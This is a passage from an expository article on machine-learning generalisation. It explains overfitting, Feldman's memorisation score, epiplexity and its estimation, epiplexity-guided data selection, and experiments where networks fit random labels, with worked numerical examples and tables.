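# Learnable structure and memorised detail: how representation learning and overfitting relate to generalisation

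## What do overfitting, memorisation and learnable structure mean?

In machine learning, a program learns a skill from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. The examples always contain two kinds of content. Some content recurs across examples, such as the shape of a cat's ears, so learning it from one photograph helps the program recognise other cats. Some is specific to one example, such as a scratch on the lens or a wrong label. A large neural network, the kind of program behind most current image and language systems, can learn both. Its generalisation, meaning how well it performs on data it did not train on, depends on what it does with each.

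### The parts of a learning system

A network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In an example from Freeborn (2026), *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, a network takes a picture of 28 by 28 pixels as a list of 784 values and outputs a probability that the picture shows a cat. The network computes this in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants, and applies a simple non-linear function, usually one that replaces negative values with zero. Such a network with a single hidden layer of 100 units has 78,601 parameters, while large modern networks have billions.

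Training sets these numbers. A loss function measures how wrong the current outputs are on the training examples, for instance by the average squared difference between the prediction and the correct value. Gradient descent then repeatedly adjusts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss most steeply. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) illustrates this with one parameter θ and the loss (θ − 1)². At θ = 3 the slope is 4, so with a step size of 0.1 the parameter moves to 2.6, then to 2.28, and so on towards 1. In the simplest models, each example changes the parameters in proportion to its current error, and the tutorial extends the same pattern to the layers of a deep network. Examples that the model already predicts well therefore have almost no effect, so late in training most of the change comes from examples it still gets wrong, including odd and mislabelled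 ones.

The aim is a low loss on new data rather than on the training examples. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) describes the usual procedure, which starts by randomly dividing the data into training data (perhaps 90%) and test data, which is never used for fitting. Error is almost always higher on the test data than on the training data. Shalizi (2016) explains why in *Evaluating Statistical Models*. For any one setting of the parameters, the loss on a finite sample equals the true expected loss plus a chance term. Minimising that sum favours settings with a low expected loss, but also settings whose chance term happens to be low on this particular sample, and we cannot tell the two apart from the training data alone.

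A hidden layer outputs a list of numbers. When researchers care more about this list than about the network's final answer, they call it a representation, and they call the part of the network that produces it the encoder. The last layer is usually a weighted sum of the representation. Researchers often use a linear probe to find out what a representation contains. They freeze the encoder, run labelled examples through it, and train only a linear classifier on the resulting vectors. If the probe can tell cats from dogs on held-out pictures, the representation contains that distinction in a form that a weighted sum can extract. A failed probe is weaker evidence, because the information may be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

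### Ten points and two curves

Suppose the true relationship between two quantities is a straight line, and someone measures it at x = 1, 2, ..., 10, with a random error of variance 1 in each measurement. A straight line has two parameters, while a polynomial of degree nine has ten, enough to pass exactly through all ten measured points.

The online textbook *Probability for Data Science* derives the average errors of a least-squares fit with d parameters, N points and noise variance σ². The training error averages σ²(1 − d/N), and the error on fresh measurements at the same positions averages σ²(1 + d/N). These formulas give the first two rows below. The other rows come from applying the same algebra to a new measurement at a single position.

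| Expected squared error | Straight line | Degree-nine polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.8 | 0 |
| New measurements at the same ten positions | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| New measurement at x = 5.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| New measurement at x = 1.5 | 1.3 | 38.7 |
| New measurement at x = 11 | 1.5 | 184,756 |

No model can have an average error below 1.0 on new data here, because every new measurement carries its own noise. The line's training error is lower, at 0.8, because even the correct kind of model fits some of the noise in its sample. The polynomial fits all of it. This adds surprisingly little error in the middle of the range, but near the ends the curve swings wildly. Its height at x = 11 is a weighted sum of the ten measured values, with weights of alternating sign and sizes up to 252. If the measurements lay exactly on a line, the large terms would cancel and the polynomial would land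 on the line too, but the noise in the measurements does not cancel, so the large weights amplify it.

Lukoševičius (2017), in *curve over fitting*, fitted polynomials to ten noisy training points from one period of a sine wave, whose values lie between −1 and 1. The degree-nine polynomial went through all ten points, but its typical (root mean square) error on ten held-out points was about 1,351. The degree-four polynomial had the lowest error on the held-out points.

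This is overfitting, which means fitting the training data in a way that makes predictions on new data worse. The flexible curve has matched what Shalizi calls "the accidents which don't repeat". Flexibility alone does not cause overfitting. When the introduction for physicists fitted polynomials to ten noiseless points from a straight line, every degree it tried predicted new points correctly. It also fitted polynomials to 100 noisy points from a tenth-order polynomial. The straight line and the cubic predicted new points better than the tenth-order fit, although only the tenth-order fit had the right form. How flexible a model can be without overfitting therefore depends on how much data there is and how noisy it is, and a model can overfit even when its form is correct.

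Shalizi generated twenty points from a parabola plus noise, fitted polynomials of degree zero to nine, and measured the error of each on 20,000 new points. Training error could only fall as the degree rose, because each higher degree includes all the lower-degree polynomials as special cases. Error on the new points fell until degree two and then climbed. Degrees zero and one underfit because a straight line cannot follow a parabola. Plotted against flexibility, test error forms a U, and for a long time the standard advice was to look for its lowest point. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes the classical conclusion that a model able to memorise arbitrary data should not generalise. Large neural networks can do both, and in some of them test error falls a second time once the model is big enough to fit all the training data, a pattern known as double descent.

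Weight decay and early stopping are two common ways to reduce overfitting without changing the number of parameters. Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss, proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so that each training step also shrinks every weight slightly towards zero. A polynomial that passes through ten noisy points usually needs large coefficients of opposite sign, which the penalty discourages. If the penalty is too strong, the curve goes flat and underfits. Early stopping limits the length of training instead. The textbook chapter *Supervised Machine Learning* shows that training error typically keeps falling with every round of gradient descent, while test error reaches a minimum and then rises. Practitioners set aside a validation set, separate from the training and test data, and stop near the point where error on it is lowest. If they used the test data for this, test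 error would no longer be a fair measure, because the stopping point would have been fitted to that data.

### Memorisation as a difference between two training runs

People often use "memorisation" and "overfitting" as near synonyms. Freeborn, for instance, describes memorisation as the rote storage of training data, often with overfitting as its mark. A stricter definition makes no reference to test error. It comes from Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, and it compares training with a given example and training without it:

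memorisation score of example i = (probability that the model gets i right when trained with i) − (probability that the model gets i right when trained without i)

The rest of the data stays the same in both terms. The probabilities reflect the randomness of training, which starts from random parameters, so in practice one estimates them by training many times and counting how often the model is right. A prediction is "right" if it matches the recorded label, even where that label is wrong.

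Suppose the example is a photograph of a penguin from behind, with the label "bird". Of 100 networks trained with it, 95 classify it as a bird, compared with only 20 of 100 networks trained on all the other examples. The score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, and Feldman suggests counting a label as memorised if its score is above some fixed value such as 0.5. A robin on a branch might score 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01, because networks that haven't trained on that photograph can still classify it correctly from what they learned from other robins.

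We can therefore infer little from high training accuracy alone. Two networks could both get every training example right, while one reaches 98% on test data and the other 60%. Feldman showed that the average memorisation score equals, in expectation, the gap between training and test accuracy, so the part of training accuracy that carries over to new data does not count as memorisation. The average score would be about 0.02 for the first network and 0.40 for the second.

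Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that applying the definition directly to 50,000 examples, to a precision of 0.1, would take millions of training runs. They instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data, so that every example was in some training sets and not in others, and the same runs could be used to score all the examples. They used 2,000 runs for ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and about 32% of its training examples scored 0.3 or more. This method measures a slightly different quantity, an average over smaller datasets, because each run leaves out many examples instead of just one.

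Shortcuts that save more computation need more care. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), which uses the same score to compare scientific image domains, removes the hardest 5% of training examples together and assumes that the other 95% hardly matter for the comparison. On a dataset like ImageNet, this would miss most of the memorised examples. Feldman and Zhang also tried to save computation, on a smaller image dataset, by training the full network once and then retraining only the last layer on each random subset. This failed completely to detect memorised examples. They concluded that most of the memorisation happens in the representation, which had already been trained on every example, including those left out when the last layer was retrained.

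The degree-nine polynomial both memorises and overfits, which may be why the two ideas are so easily confused. It passes through the tenth measurement whatever its value, but the degree-eight curve through the other nine misses that measurement by an expected squared error of 48,620. Memorisation concerns a single example and what a model would do without it, whereas overfitting concerns error on new data. A network could in principle store one mislabelled photograph and treat every other picture exactly as before, which would give a high memorisation score with no overfitting. How often real networks come close to this is an empirical question.

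### Structure, and three things that look like its opposite

Freeborn borrows a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: a pattern in data is real if some description of it is shorter than listing the data and predicts better than chance. The straight line passes, summarising ten measurements with two numbers. The degree-nine polynomial needs ten numbers for the same ten measurements, so it compresses nothing. From here on, structure means a regularity that a given learner can extract and that also holds for new data from the same source. Structure therefore depends on the learner. A sine wave is perfectly regular, but a program that can only fit straight lines will extract very little of it. The definition of epiplexity, a recent measure of learnable content, includes this dependence.

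The remaining detail includes both random errors and rare but correct examples, which have quite different consequences. In a collection of bird photographs, a sparrow might be labelled "duck" because somebody clicked the wrong button. That label is random noise, because nothing in the other pictures predicts the error and no future picture will repeat it. Another picture might be the only penguin in the collection. Its label is equally hard to predict from the rest, but it is correct and will also apply to the next penguin. *APEX* (2026) separates such cases by the kind of uncertainty involved, since more data can reduce the uncertainty about the penguin but not about the wrong click.

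The memorisation score does not distinguish useful rare examples from useless or mislabelled ones, as *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, points out. Both score high, but only learning the useful ones helps with other examples. Feldman argues that the problem is not just the choice of score. In a dataset of 50,000 pictures, a type of bird that makes up one in 50,000 of the source will appear about once, but a type that makes up one in 50 million may also appear once by luck. No algorithm can determine from a single photograph which type it has. Learning the first improves predictions on later pictures, because more birds of that type will appear, while learning the second is practically worthless.

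Spurious features differ from both noise and rare details. Suppose nearly all the ducks in the collection were photographed swimming, and nearly all the sparrows sitting in trees. A network can then do well by detecting water. Thousands of pictures share this pattern, so the network doesn't need to memorise any single one, and their memorisation scores stay low. The pattern also holds in the test data, which came from the same collection, so it counts as structure for that source. It fails only when conditions change, for example when a duck is photographed on a lawn. A test set split off at random from the original data will not reveal the problem, however large it is.

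## Can the learnable part of a dataset be measured apart from its randomness?

Counting parameters, as with the straight line and the degree-nine polynomial, is a crude way to compare descriptions, because a parameter can have two digits or twenty. Information theory counts bits instead, so we can ask how many of a dataset's bits describe regularities that a learner could use again and how many describe noise. The two classical measures of information cannot separate these two kinds of bits, and both measures are highest for pure noise.

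### Why the classical measures count noise

An outcome with probability P carries log₂(1/P) bits of information, so rarer outcomes carry more. The Shannon entropy of a source is the average over its outcomes, which is also the lowest average number of bits per outcome needed to record what the source produces. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per flip, the maximum for two outcomes, although there is nothing to learn from its flips except that the coin is fair.

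The Kolmogorov complexity of a single string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The string "01" repeated 500 times has a very short program. A typical record of 1,000 fair coin flips does not, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Fewer than one in 1,000 such records has a program even 10 bits shorter than the record itself. Random noise therefore scores highest on this measure too.

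The same mismatch appears in physics. The blog post *The First Law of Complexodynamics* discusses physicist Sean Carroll's question of why the complexity of physical systems seems to rise, peak and then fall, while entropy only rises. Milk poured into coffee forms its most intricate swirls partway through mixing, long before entropy peaks.

Sophistication, which Koppel introduced in 1988, was an early attempt to measure only the structure. A simple version uses sets of strings in which the given string is a typical member, meaning that picking it out of the set takes nearly as many bits as picking out a random member. The sophistication is the length of the shortest program that describes such a set. For 1,000 fair flips, the set of all strings of length 1,000 qualifies, and a very short program can describe it, so the sophistication of noise is close to zero. The sophistication of the repeating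 string is also close to zero, because a very short program can describe the set that contains only that string.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains why sophistication is of little use for machine learning. Strings with high sophistication exist, but nobody can prove that any particular string's sophistication exceeds a fixed bound, often no more than a few thousand bits. The definition also puts no limit on how long a program may run, so anything a simple process could eventually produce counts as simple. Adding a time limit in the obvious way makes the measure worse, because a short program that runs any other program with a timer can then serve as the "structure" of every string, and all strings get practically the same score.

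### Describing the model and the data separately

The minimum description length principle offers a more practical split. It compares candidate models H of some data x by the total length of a description in two parts:

L(x) = minimum over H of [ L(H) − log₂ P(x | H) ]

L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the model. The other term is the number of bits needed to record the data once the model is known, which is small if the model gives the data a high probability.

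Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and a record of 1,000 flips contains 900 heads. A code based on the correct model uses 0.15 bits for each head and 3.32 bits for each tail, or about 469 bits in all. Describing the model takes only a number for the bias. Five bits can specify one of 32 values, and rounding the bias to the nearest one adds at most about two bits to the encoded data. The table leaves out that rounding and the few bits needed to specify the type of model.

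| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for these 1,000 flips | Total | Bits for the next 1,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Coin with 90% heads | 5 | 469 | 474 | about 469 |
| Lookup table of all the flips | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 (no prediction) |

In these terms, the lookup table is memorisation. It reproduces the data perfectly, but only by moving all 1,000 bits from one column to another, and it doesn't help predict the next flips. Memorising only some of the flips doesn't shorten the total description either. For example, recording that flip 417 was a tail takes about 10 bits for the position and saves only 3.3.

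The same arithmetic applies to the lone penguin in a collection of bird photographs. If a fact about penguins takes more bits to state than it saves on one picture, the shortest description leaves it out, just as it leaves out a wrong label. In a larger collection with many penguins, the same fact saves bits on each of their pictures and becomes part of the model. The boundary between structure and randomness therefore depends on the amount of data, and rare but correct details can count as randomness.

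### Epiplexity and the learner's computation

Finzi and colleagues turned the two-part description into a measure of data by adding a limit on computation. Let X be a whole dataset, regarded as a random draw from its source, and let T be the number of steps that a program may take. The program P must be able to calculate the probability of any possible dataset, and to generate datasets with those probabilities, within T steps. Then

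P* = the program that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

epiplexity S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

Here |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over draws of X. Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is the length of the best model that runs within the time limit, and time-bounded entropy is what remains unpredictable under that model. For the weighted coin, epiplexity is about 5 bits, plus a constant for the rest of the program, and time-bounded entropy is about 469 bits. For a fair coin, epiplexity is only the constant and time-bounded entropy is 1,000 bits. A conditional version for tasks such as classification counts only the structure needed to predict labels from images, not the structure of the images themselves.

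The limit T matters most for data that look random but are not. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that expands a small random seed into a long string that looks random. If it expands 128 bits into a million, the output has a Shannon entropy of at most 128 bits, and its Kolmogorov complexity is not much more than 128 bits plus the length of the generator. Neither figure is useful to a learner that cannot recover the seed.

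For learners limited to polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the data's length, Finzi and colleagues proved that

n − 2 − nε < H ≤ n + c and S ≤ c + nε

where n is the length of the output, c is a constant, and ε is the tiny advantage that such a learner could have in telling the output from true noise. Nearly all of the string counts as random and almost none of it as structure. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

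A dataset can also have more learnable structure for a learner with less computation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* (2026), a blog post that explains the paper, gives the example of all the theorems that the proof-checking program Lean accepts. With unlimited time, a very short program could produce them by trying every possible string and keeping those that pass. A learner with limited time would probably do better with a longer program that contains the most common patterns of argument, so the theorems have higher epiplexity for that learner.

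Little has been proved about how much epiplexity real data has. Assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), Finzi and colleagues proved that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of its length. This lower bound grows very slowly, and the proof does not produce an example of such data. The evidence for larger amounts comes from training neural networks.

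### Estimating it from a training run

Nobody can search through all programs, so researchers train neural networks and work out how few bits would describe the result. The size of the stored parameters is a poor measure, because a network with billions of parameters takes up as much space after a few training examples, when it has learned hardly anything, as it does at the end of training. Finzi and colleagues instead use two methods that describe the training run, since anyone who replays the run will get the same network.

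The simpler method uses prequential coding. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the next batch of data using the network's current predictions, and then both sides train on that batch, so their networks stay identical. The total cost is the area under the loss curve. That total covers the data as well as the network, so one subtracts the cost of encoding the same data with the final network:

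bits for the network ≈ sum over batches of [ log₂ 1/P_then(batch) − log₂ 1/P_final(batch) ]

This is the area between the loss curve and its final level. For the coin, it matches the 5 bits found earlier. If a program predicts each flip from the proportion of heads so far, starting from one imaginary head and one imaginary tail, encoding the 1,000 flips with its predictions takes about 474 bits. Encoding them all with its final estimate of the bias would take 469, and the 5-bit difference is the area. The area is large only when the loss keeps falling for a long time. It is small for a fair coin, because the loss never falls by much, and for a repeating string, because the loss falls almost at once.

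However, the subtraction is only a heuristic. It relies on an identity for Kolmogorov complexity: the bits for the network equal the bits for the network and data together minus the bits for the data given the network. Training gives only upper bounds on the last two quantities, and the difference between two upper bounds can be too high or too low. The identity also guarantees only that a program of the right length exists, and that program might exceed the time limit. The subtraction doesn't produce a file of that length from which someone could rebuild the network.

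The estimate also depends on each batch being new. When a network trains on the same examples again, its loss falls partly because it has memorised them, and the area then counts memorised detail as structure.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the more rigorous method, which uses two networks, a student and a teacher. The student generates numbered candidate batches of artificial data from its own current predictions, using a random number generator whose seed the receiver also has. The teacher trains on real data at the same time, and the sender uses it to choose one candidate by a rule that makes the chosen batches follow the teacher's probabilities. The sender records only the number of the chosen candidate, the student trains on that batch, and the process repeats. The receiver can regenerate each chosen batch from its number and so repeat the student's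 whole training without the teacher or the real data.

Each message takes about as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the student from the teacher, which is the average of log₂(teacher's probability / student's probability) over data from the teacher. If the student still gives heads a probability of 50% and the teacher gives 90%, the divergence is 0.53 bits per flip. Once the student also gives 90%, the divergence is zero, although the flips are as random as ever. The total therefore excludes the randomness of the flips. Each message also carries a small overhead, which is negligible for large batches.

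The number of trials needed to find the chosen candidates grows exponentially with the divergence. Qiu and colleagues therefore calculate the length of the code without producing it, by letting the teacher generate the student's data directly. This takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training. The result is a valid upper limit for the student, but not for the teacher that trained on real data. It can still be too high, because it includes things the student learned early and later forgot.

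When Finzi and colleagues compared the methods, the area under the curve was typically several times larger than the teacher-student estimate. The two measures ranked the datasets fairly similarly by how much structure they had, particularly within groups of similar datasets. The area therefore seems adequate for a rough ranking, but the absolute numbers are unreliable.

### What the measurements found

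The cleanest test used elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that are either 0 or 1, and a fixed rule determines every cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Eight bits are enough to specify a rule. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead, and estimated the information in 100 million tokens of output given the starting rows. (A token is one unit of a sequence, such as a character, a word piece or a pixel.)

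| Rule | Behaviour | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Falls quickly, then flat | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | No progress | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Complex, partly predictable | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

Under all three rules, the starting row determines the final row, so the Shannon entropy of the final row given the starting row is zero. The programs that generate the datasets are also equally short. Only a measure that accounts for the learner's limits could tell these datasets apart.

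A follow-up experiment with rule 54 varied the amount of compute. One group of networks predicted the row 64 steps ahead directly, while another first predicted a series of intermediate rows. With little compute, direct prediction gave the shorter description, and its epiplexity rose as compute increased, probably because the networks were learning more of the moving patterns that the rule produces and how they collide. Above a certain amount of compute, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned the short rule itself and had enough compute to apply it repeatedly. Finzi and colleagues expect such a drop to be unusual, and think that for natural data more compute will generally reveal more structure.

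The order of the data can also affect its measured structure and randomness. Finzi and colleagues wrote out chess games from the website Lichess in two ways, with the final board either after the moves or before them. Shannon entropy is the same for both because the content is identical. But working out the final board only requires applying the moves in turn, whereas predicting the moves from the final board requires inferring how the game could have reached it. They trained networks of 1 million to 160 million parameters on 5 billion tokens. Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were both higher with the board first, although the difference vanished at small compute budgets.

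They then trained one pair of these networks further on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks. The board-first network, whose ordering had produced the higher training loss, was clearly more accurate at judging which side had the better position and by how much. The two networks were about equal at solving difficult chess puzzles.

Finzi and colleagues also used the teacher-student method to compare web text (OpenWebText), chess games, and small greyscale images (CIFAR-5M) with one token per pixel. They used 5 billion tokens of each, according to the main text and experimental details, though one caption gives 1 billion. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then images, even though the images had the most total information. Over 99% of the image information was random, mostly the exact brightness of individual pixels. In all three datasets, structure was only a tiny fraction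 of the total information.

For much larger datasets they relied on published scaling laws, which are formulas for how the loss falls as networks and datasets grow. If the part of the loss due to limited data falls as (D₀/D)^β with the number of training tokens D, then the area method gives, for a dataset of D tokens and unlimited compute,

S = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β)

With the constants listed for language, the formula estimates that a trillion tokens contain about 90 billion bits of structure, or 11 gigabytes, which is roughly 3% of the total. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, it gives about 5 billion bits, or 0.15%. These estimates have the same weakness as the area method. They also depend on how the data is divided into tokens. The estimate for images rose considerably when a learned codebook replaced raw pixels.

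Qiu and colleagues later added two controls, random strings and trivially repeating strings, again with 5 billion tokens of each kind of data. The teacher-student code was short for both, longer for images and longest for text. The full prequential code, without the subtraction, gave similar values for random strings, images and text, because the randomness of the data accounted for most of its length. Storing the parameters at a few bits each gave a value that depended mainly on the size of the network.

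### Code length and overfitting

The length of a model's description also limits how badly the model can overfit. Qiu and colleagues use a standard result of this kind. For a model h with a description of L bits, n independent training examples and an error rate between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ training error + √[ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a model of 1,000 bits can do at most 8 percentage points worse on new data than in training. If the labels are yes or no and the model stores one bit per label, the limit rises to 59 points, so even a perfect training score doesn't guarantee better accuracy than guessing.

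They applied a related bound to language models and found that larger networks had better guarantees when all of them trained once on the same 2 billion tokens. Larger networks also needed fewer bits to reach a given loss, despite having more parameters. When a network instead trained repeatedly on 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling but its code grew faster, and the best guarantee came after about one pass. A guarantee is only an upper limit, so error on new text may not have begun to rise at that point. However, a longer code is a sign of more structure only while the data is fresh. On repeated data, part of the added length is memorised detail, so they ranked their datasets using a single pass.

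### Using epiplexity to choose training data

A shorter model is safer, then, when the dataset is fixed, but someone choosing training data may do better with data that requires a longer model, because the network learns more from it and some of what it learns may be useful elsewhere. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They first trained a separate network of 124 million parameters on each of the five largest parts of the Pile, a well-known text collection. Parts with higher estimated epiplexity produced networks with better average scores on seven tests of language ability (correlation 0.88, p = 0.05), though with only five points this result is at most suggestive.

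Their selection method, EpiSelect, repeatedly fits a scaling law to each domain's loss during training, accounting for the effect of text from other domains. It uses these curves to predict how much the area estimate would grow with more text from each domain, then takes more of the next batches from the domains with the largest predicted gains. Su and colleagues compared it with sampling in proportion to domain size and with ADO, an earlier method that gives more weight to domains whose loss is falling quickly. The table gives average accuracy on ten tests after training on 15 billion tokens, with the standard deviation over three runs.

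| Network size | Proportional sampling | ADO | EpiSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 38.7 ± 0.5% | 39.4 ± 0.2% | 39.5 ± 0.3% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 42.2 ± 0.2% | 42.8 ± 0.2% | 43.3 ± 0.1% |

For the smaller network, EpiSelect and ADO are indistinguishable, and for the larger one the advantage is half a percentage point. The choice of benchmark can matter more than the choice of method. Su and colleagues found that training on only the largest part of the Pile beat ADO, so they ran this comparison on the Common Pile, which is more balanced.

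EpiGen, their other method, trains one network, the generator, to write text for a second, the learner. Both start as copies of the language model GPT-2. After each round, the generator receives an epiplexity reward, which is the amount by which the learner's loss has fallen on all the synthetic text so far. This reward avoided the heavy repetition that came from rewarding text a language model could easily predict, and the drift towards noise that came from a reward based only on the newest batch.

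The benefit for the learner was less clear. Its average score on seven language-understanding tasks rose from 73.9 to 76.7, but a learner trained on text from an untouched GPT-2 reached 76.0, so most of the gain did not come from the epiplexity reward. The learner also became slightly worse at predicting real text. When both networks started from random parameters, the method made almost no difference to the score.

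### Structure that does not serve the task

These modest results fit a limit that Finzi and colleagues state. Epiplexity measures how much structure a network extracts, regardless of what that structure describes. The water behind the ducks shortens the description, so it counts in full. Suppose every image in a collection has a colour and a shape, which vary equally and independently. An encoder that records only colour could extract as many bits as one that records only shape, but it would be useless for telling shapes apart.

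*Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) examines a score that Zhang and Levin had proposed as a fast approximation to epiplexity. The score is computed from a fixed random network, called the observer, and a linear formula that predicts the encoder's output from the observer's. For a given overall size of the formula's weights, the score is highest when they are spread evenly over many directions. The paper proves that two representations can have identical scores even though a linear classifier can be right every time with one and do no better than chance with the other.

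They also trained image encoders on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs without labels, using three objectives of this type. The table shows the accuracy of a linear probe over the 1,000 classes, where guessing would give 0.1%.

| What training rewarded | What the observer received | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The original score | Whole images | 3.19% |
| The original score | Partly masked images | 7.02% |
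| How much of the encoder's output the observer could predict | Partly masked images, with added information on how the parts relate | 3.30% |

In a separate test on held-out images, a shared observer removed 84% of the prediction error for the encoder in the bottom row and 19% for the encoder in the middle row, though the middle-row encoder classified more than twice as well. All three encoders are weak after only ten passes through the data, so we can infer little from the experiment about how a good one would behave. Still, hiding parts of the image from the observer more than doubled accuracy without any change to the formula for the score.

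## What does a network learn when its labels are random?

We cannot tell from measures such as epiplexity whether a network has extracted the structure its task needs. Experiments with random labels use a task that has no such structure. When every training image is given a random label, nothing in an image predicts its label, so a network can beat chance on the training set only by memorising individual examples.

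### Fitting labels that mean nothing

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues ran this test in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), using CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, such as cats and automobiles. They trained each network once with the true labels and once with random ones, keeping all other settings the same. The table shows their results without weight decay or other measures against overfitting. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image.

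| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

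With true labels, all four networks reached 100% on the training images. Random labels took longer to fit, but only by a small constant factor. Since Feldman's average memorisation score equals the gap between training and test accuracy, Inception's score rises from about 0.14 with true labels to 0.90 with random ones. The random labels carry about 166,000 bits (50,000 × log₂ 10), or a tenth of a bit for each of Inception's parameters. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network learned 95% of the random labels and got 0.11% of the test images right, about the same as guessing.

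Zhang and colleagues also shuffled the pixels of each image differently, or replaced them with random noise, and the networks still fitted the training set. The networks began to fit noise images sooner than photographs with random labels, possibly because two noise images differ more from each other than two photographs of cats do.

These results are awkward for any explanation of generalisation based on the size or flexibility of the model. One standard measure of flexibility, Rademacher complexity, is almost the same experiment written as a definition. For n images xᵢ, draw labels σᵢ of +1 or −1 at random, and find the function h, among all those the network could compute, that matches them best:

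R = average over random labels of [ maximum over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

A theorem then limits the error on new data to the training error plus R and a small allowance for chance. If the network can fit any labels, R is close to 1, and the theorem permits an error rate of 100%. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* points out that such bounds are valid but loose. The problem extends beyond these bounds, though. Inception had the same parameters and training procedure in both runs, yet its test accuracy was 86% in one and 10% in the other. Factors shared by both runs can't explain this difference, so an explanation has to include the data.

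*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that the results can't be due to training reaching only a small, simple part of what the network could represent, because if that part were simple, the networks could not have fitted the random labels. Measures against overfitting don't account for the results either. When Zhang and colleagues switched off all three that they used on ImageNet, test accuracy fell from 78% to 60%, still far above chance. With two of them switched on, weight decay and dropout (which sets random parts of a layer's output to zero during training), the network still learned 91% of the random labels.

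### Patterns first, noise later

A network that can memorise everything may still learn in another way when the labels are real. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network for one epoch (one pass through the training data) from each of 100 random starting points. With real data, the network classified many examples correctly almost every time and others incorrectly almost every time. With random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty, as one would expect if the network had to learn them more or less separately.

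They then gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images. Accuracy on clean validation images peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then fell as it learned the remaining labels. Meanwhile, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255 was enough to change the predicted class for a growing share of images.

*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) measured this order in fully connected networks. With 20% to 80% of the labels corrupted, the networks at epoch 5 predicted the correct class for 83% to 96% of the mislabelled examples, and the recorded wrong label for at most 3%. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6. Memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12, and by epoch 200 the networks reproduced at least 96% of the wrong labels. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found the same order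 in language models that learned addition from data that included errors such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The models first gave the correct sum, 5485, and only later the wrong one.

Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, offers an explanation. The gradient for the whole training set is the sum of the gradients for single examples, so a parameter change that helps many examples gets more contributions than one that helps a single example.

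A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose 100 photographs of cats all show whiskers, and each has one detail that no other photograph has. A model gives photograph i the score w + pᵢ, where w is the weight on whiskers and pᵢ is the weight on that photograph's unique detail. A positive score means "cat". Labels are +1 for "cat" and −1 for "not cat", and the loss is half the squared difference between score and label, summed over all photographs. Every weight starts at zero. In training, each photograph contributes its current error to the updates of w and its own pᵢ, and at the start this error equals its label.

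| Labels of the 100 cats | Total push on w | Size of push on each pᵢ | Initial rate at which the loss falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100 | 1 | 10,100 |
| 10 wrong | 80 | 1 | 6,500 |
| Random (54 "cat", 46 "not cat") | 8 | 1 | 164 |

The last column is the sum of the squared pushes. The pushes on w add up when the labels are correct but mostly cancel when they are random. With random labels, the network therefore does nearly all its fitting through the private weights, each of which is pushed by only one photograph.

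In the middle row, with a step size of 0.005, w is 0.4 after one step and the private weights are 0.005 in size, so all 100 photographs score about 0.4. The model already classifies the ten mislabelled cats as cats. The whisker weight soon settles near 0.8, which leaves little error on the correctly labelled photographs. Only the ten mislabelled photographs still have large errors. Each error keeps changing that photograph's private weight, but the scores don't turn negative until step 118.

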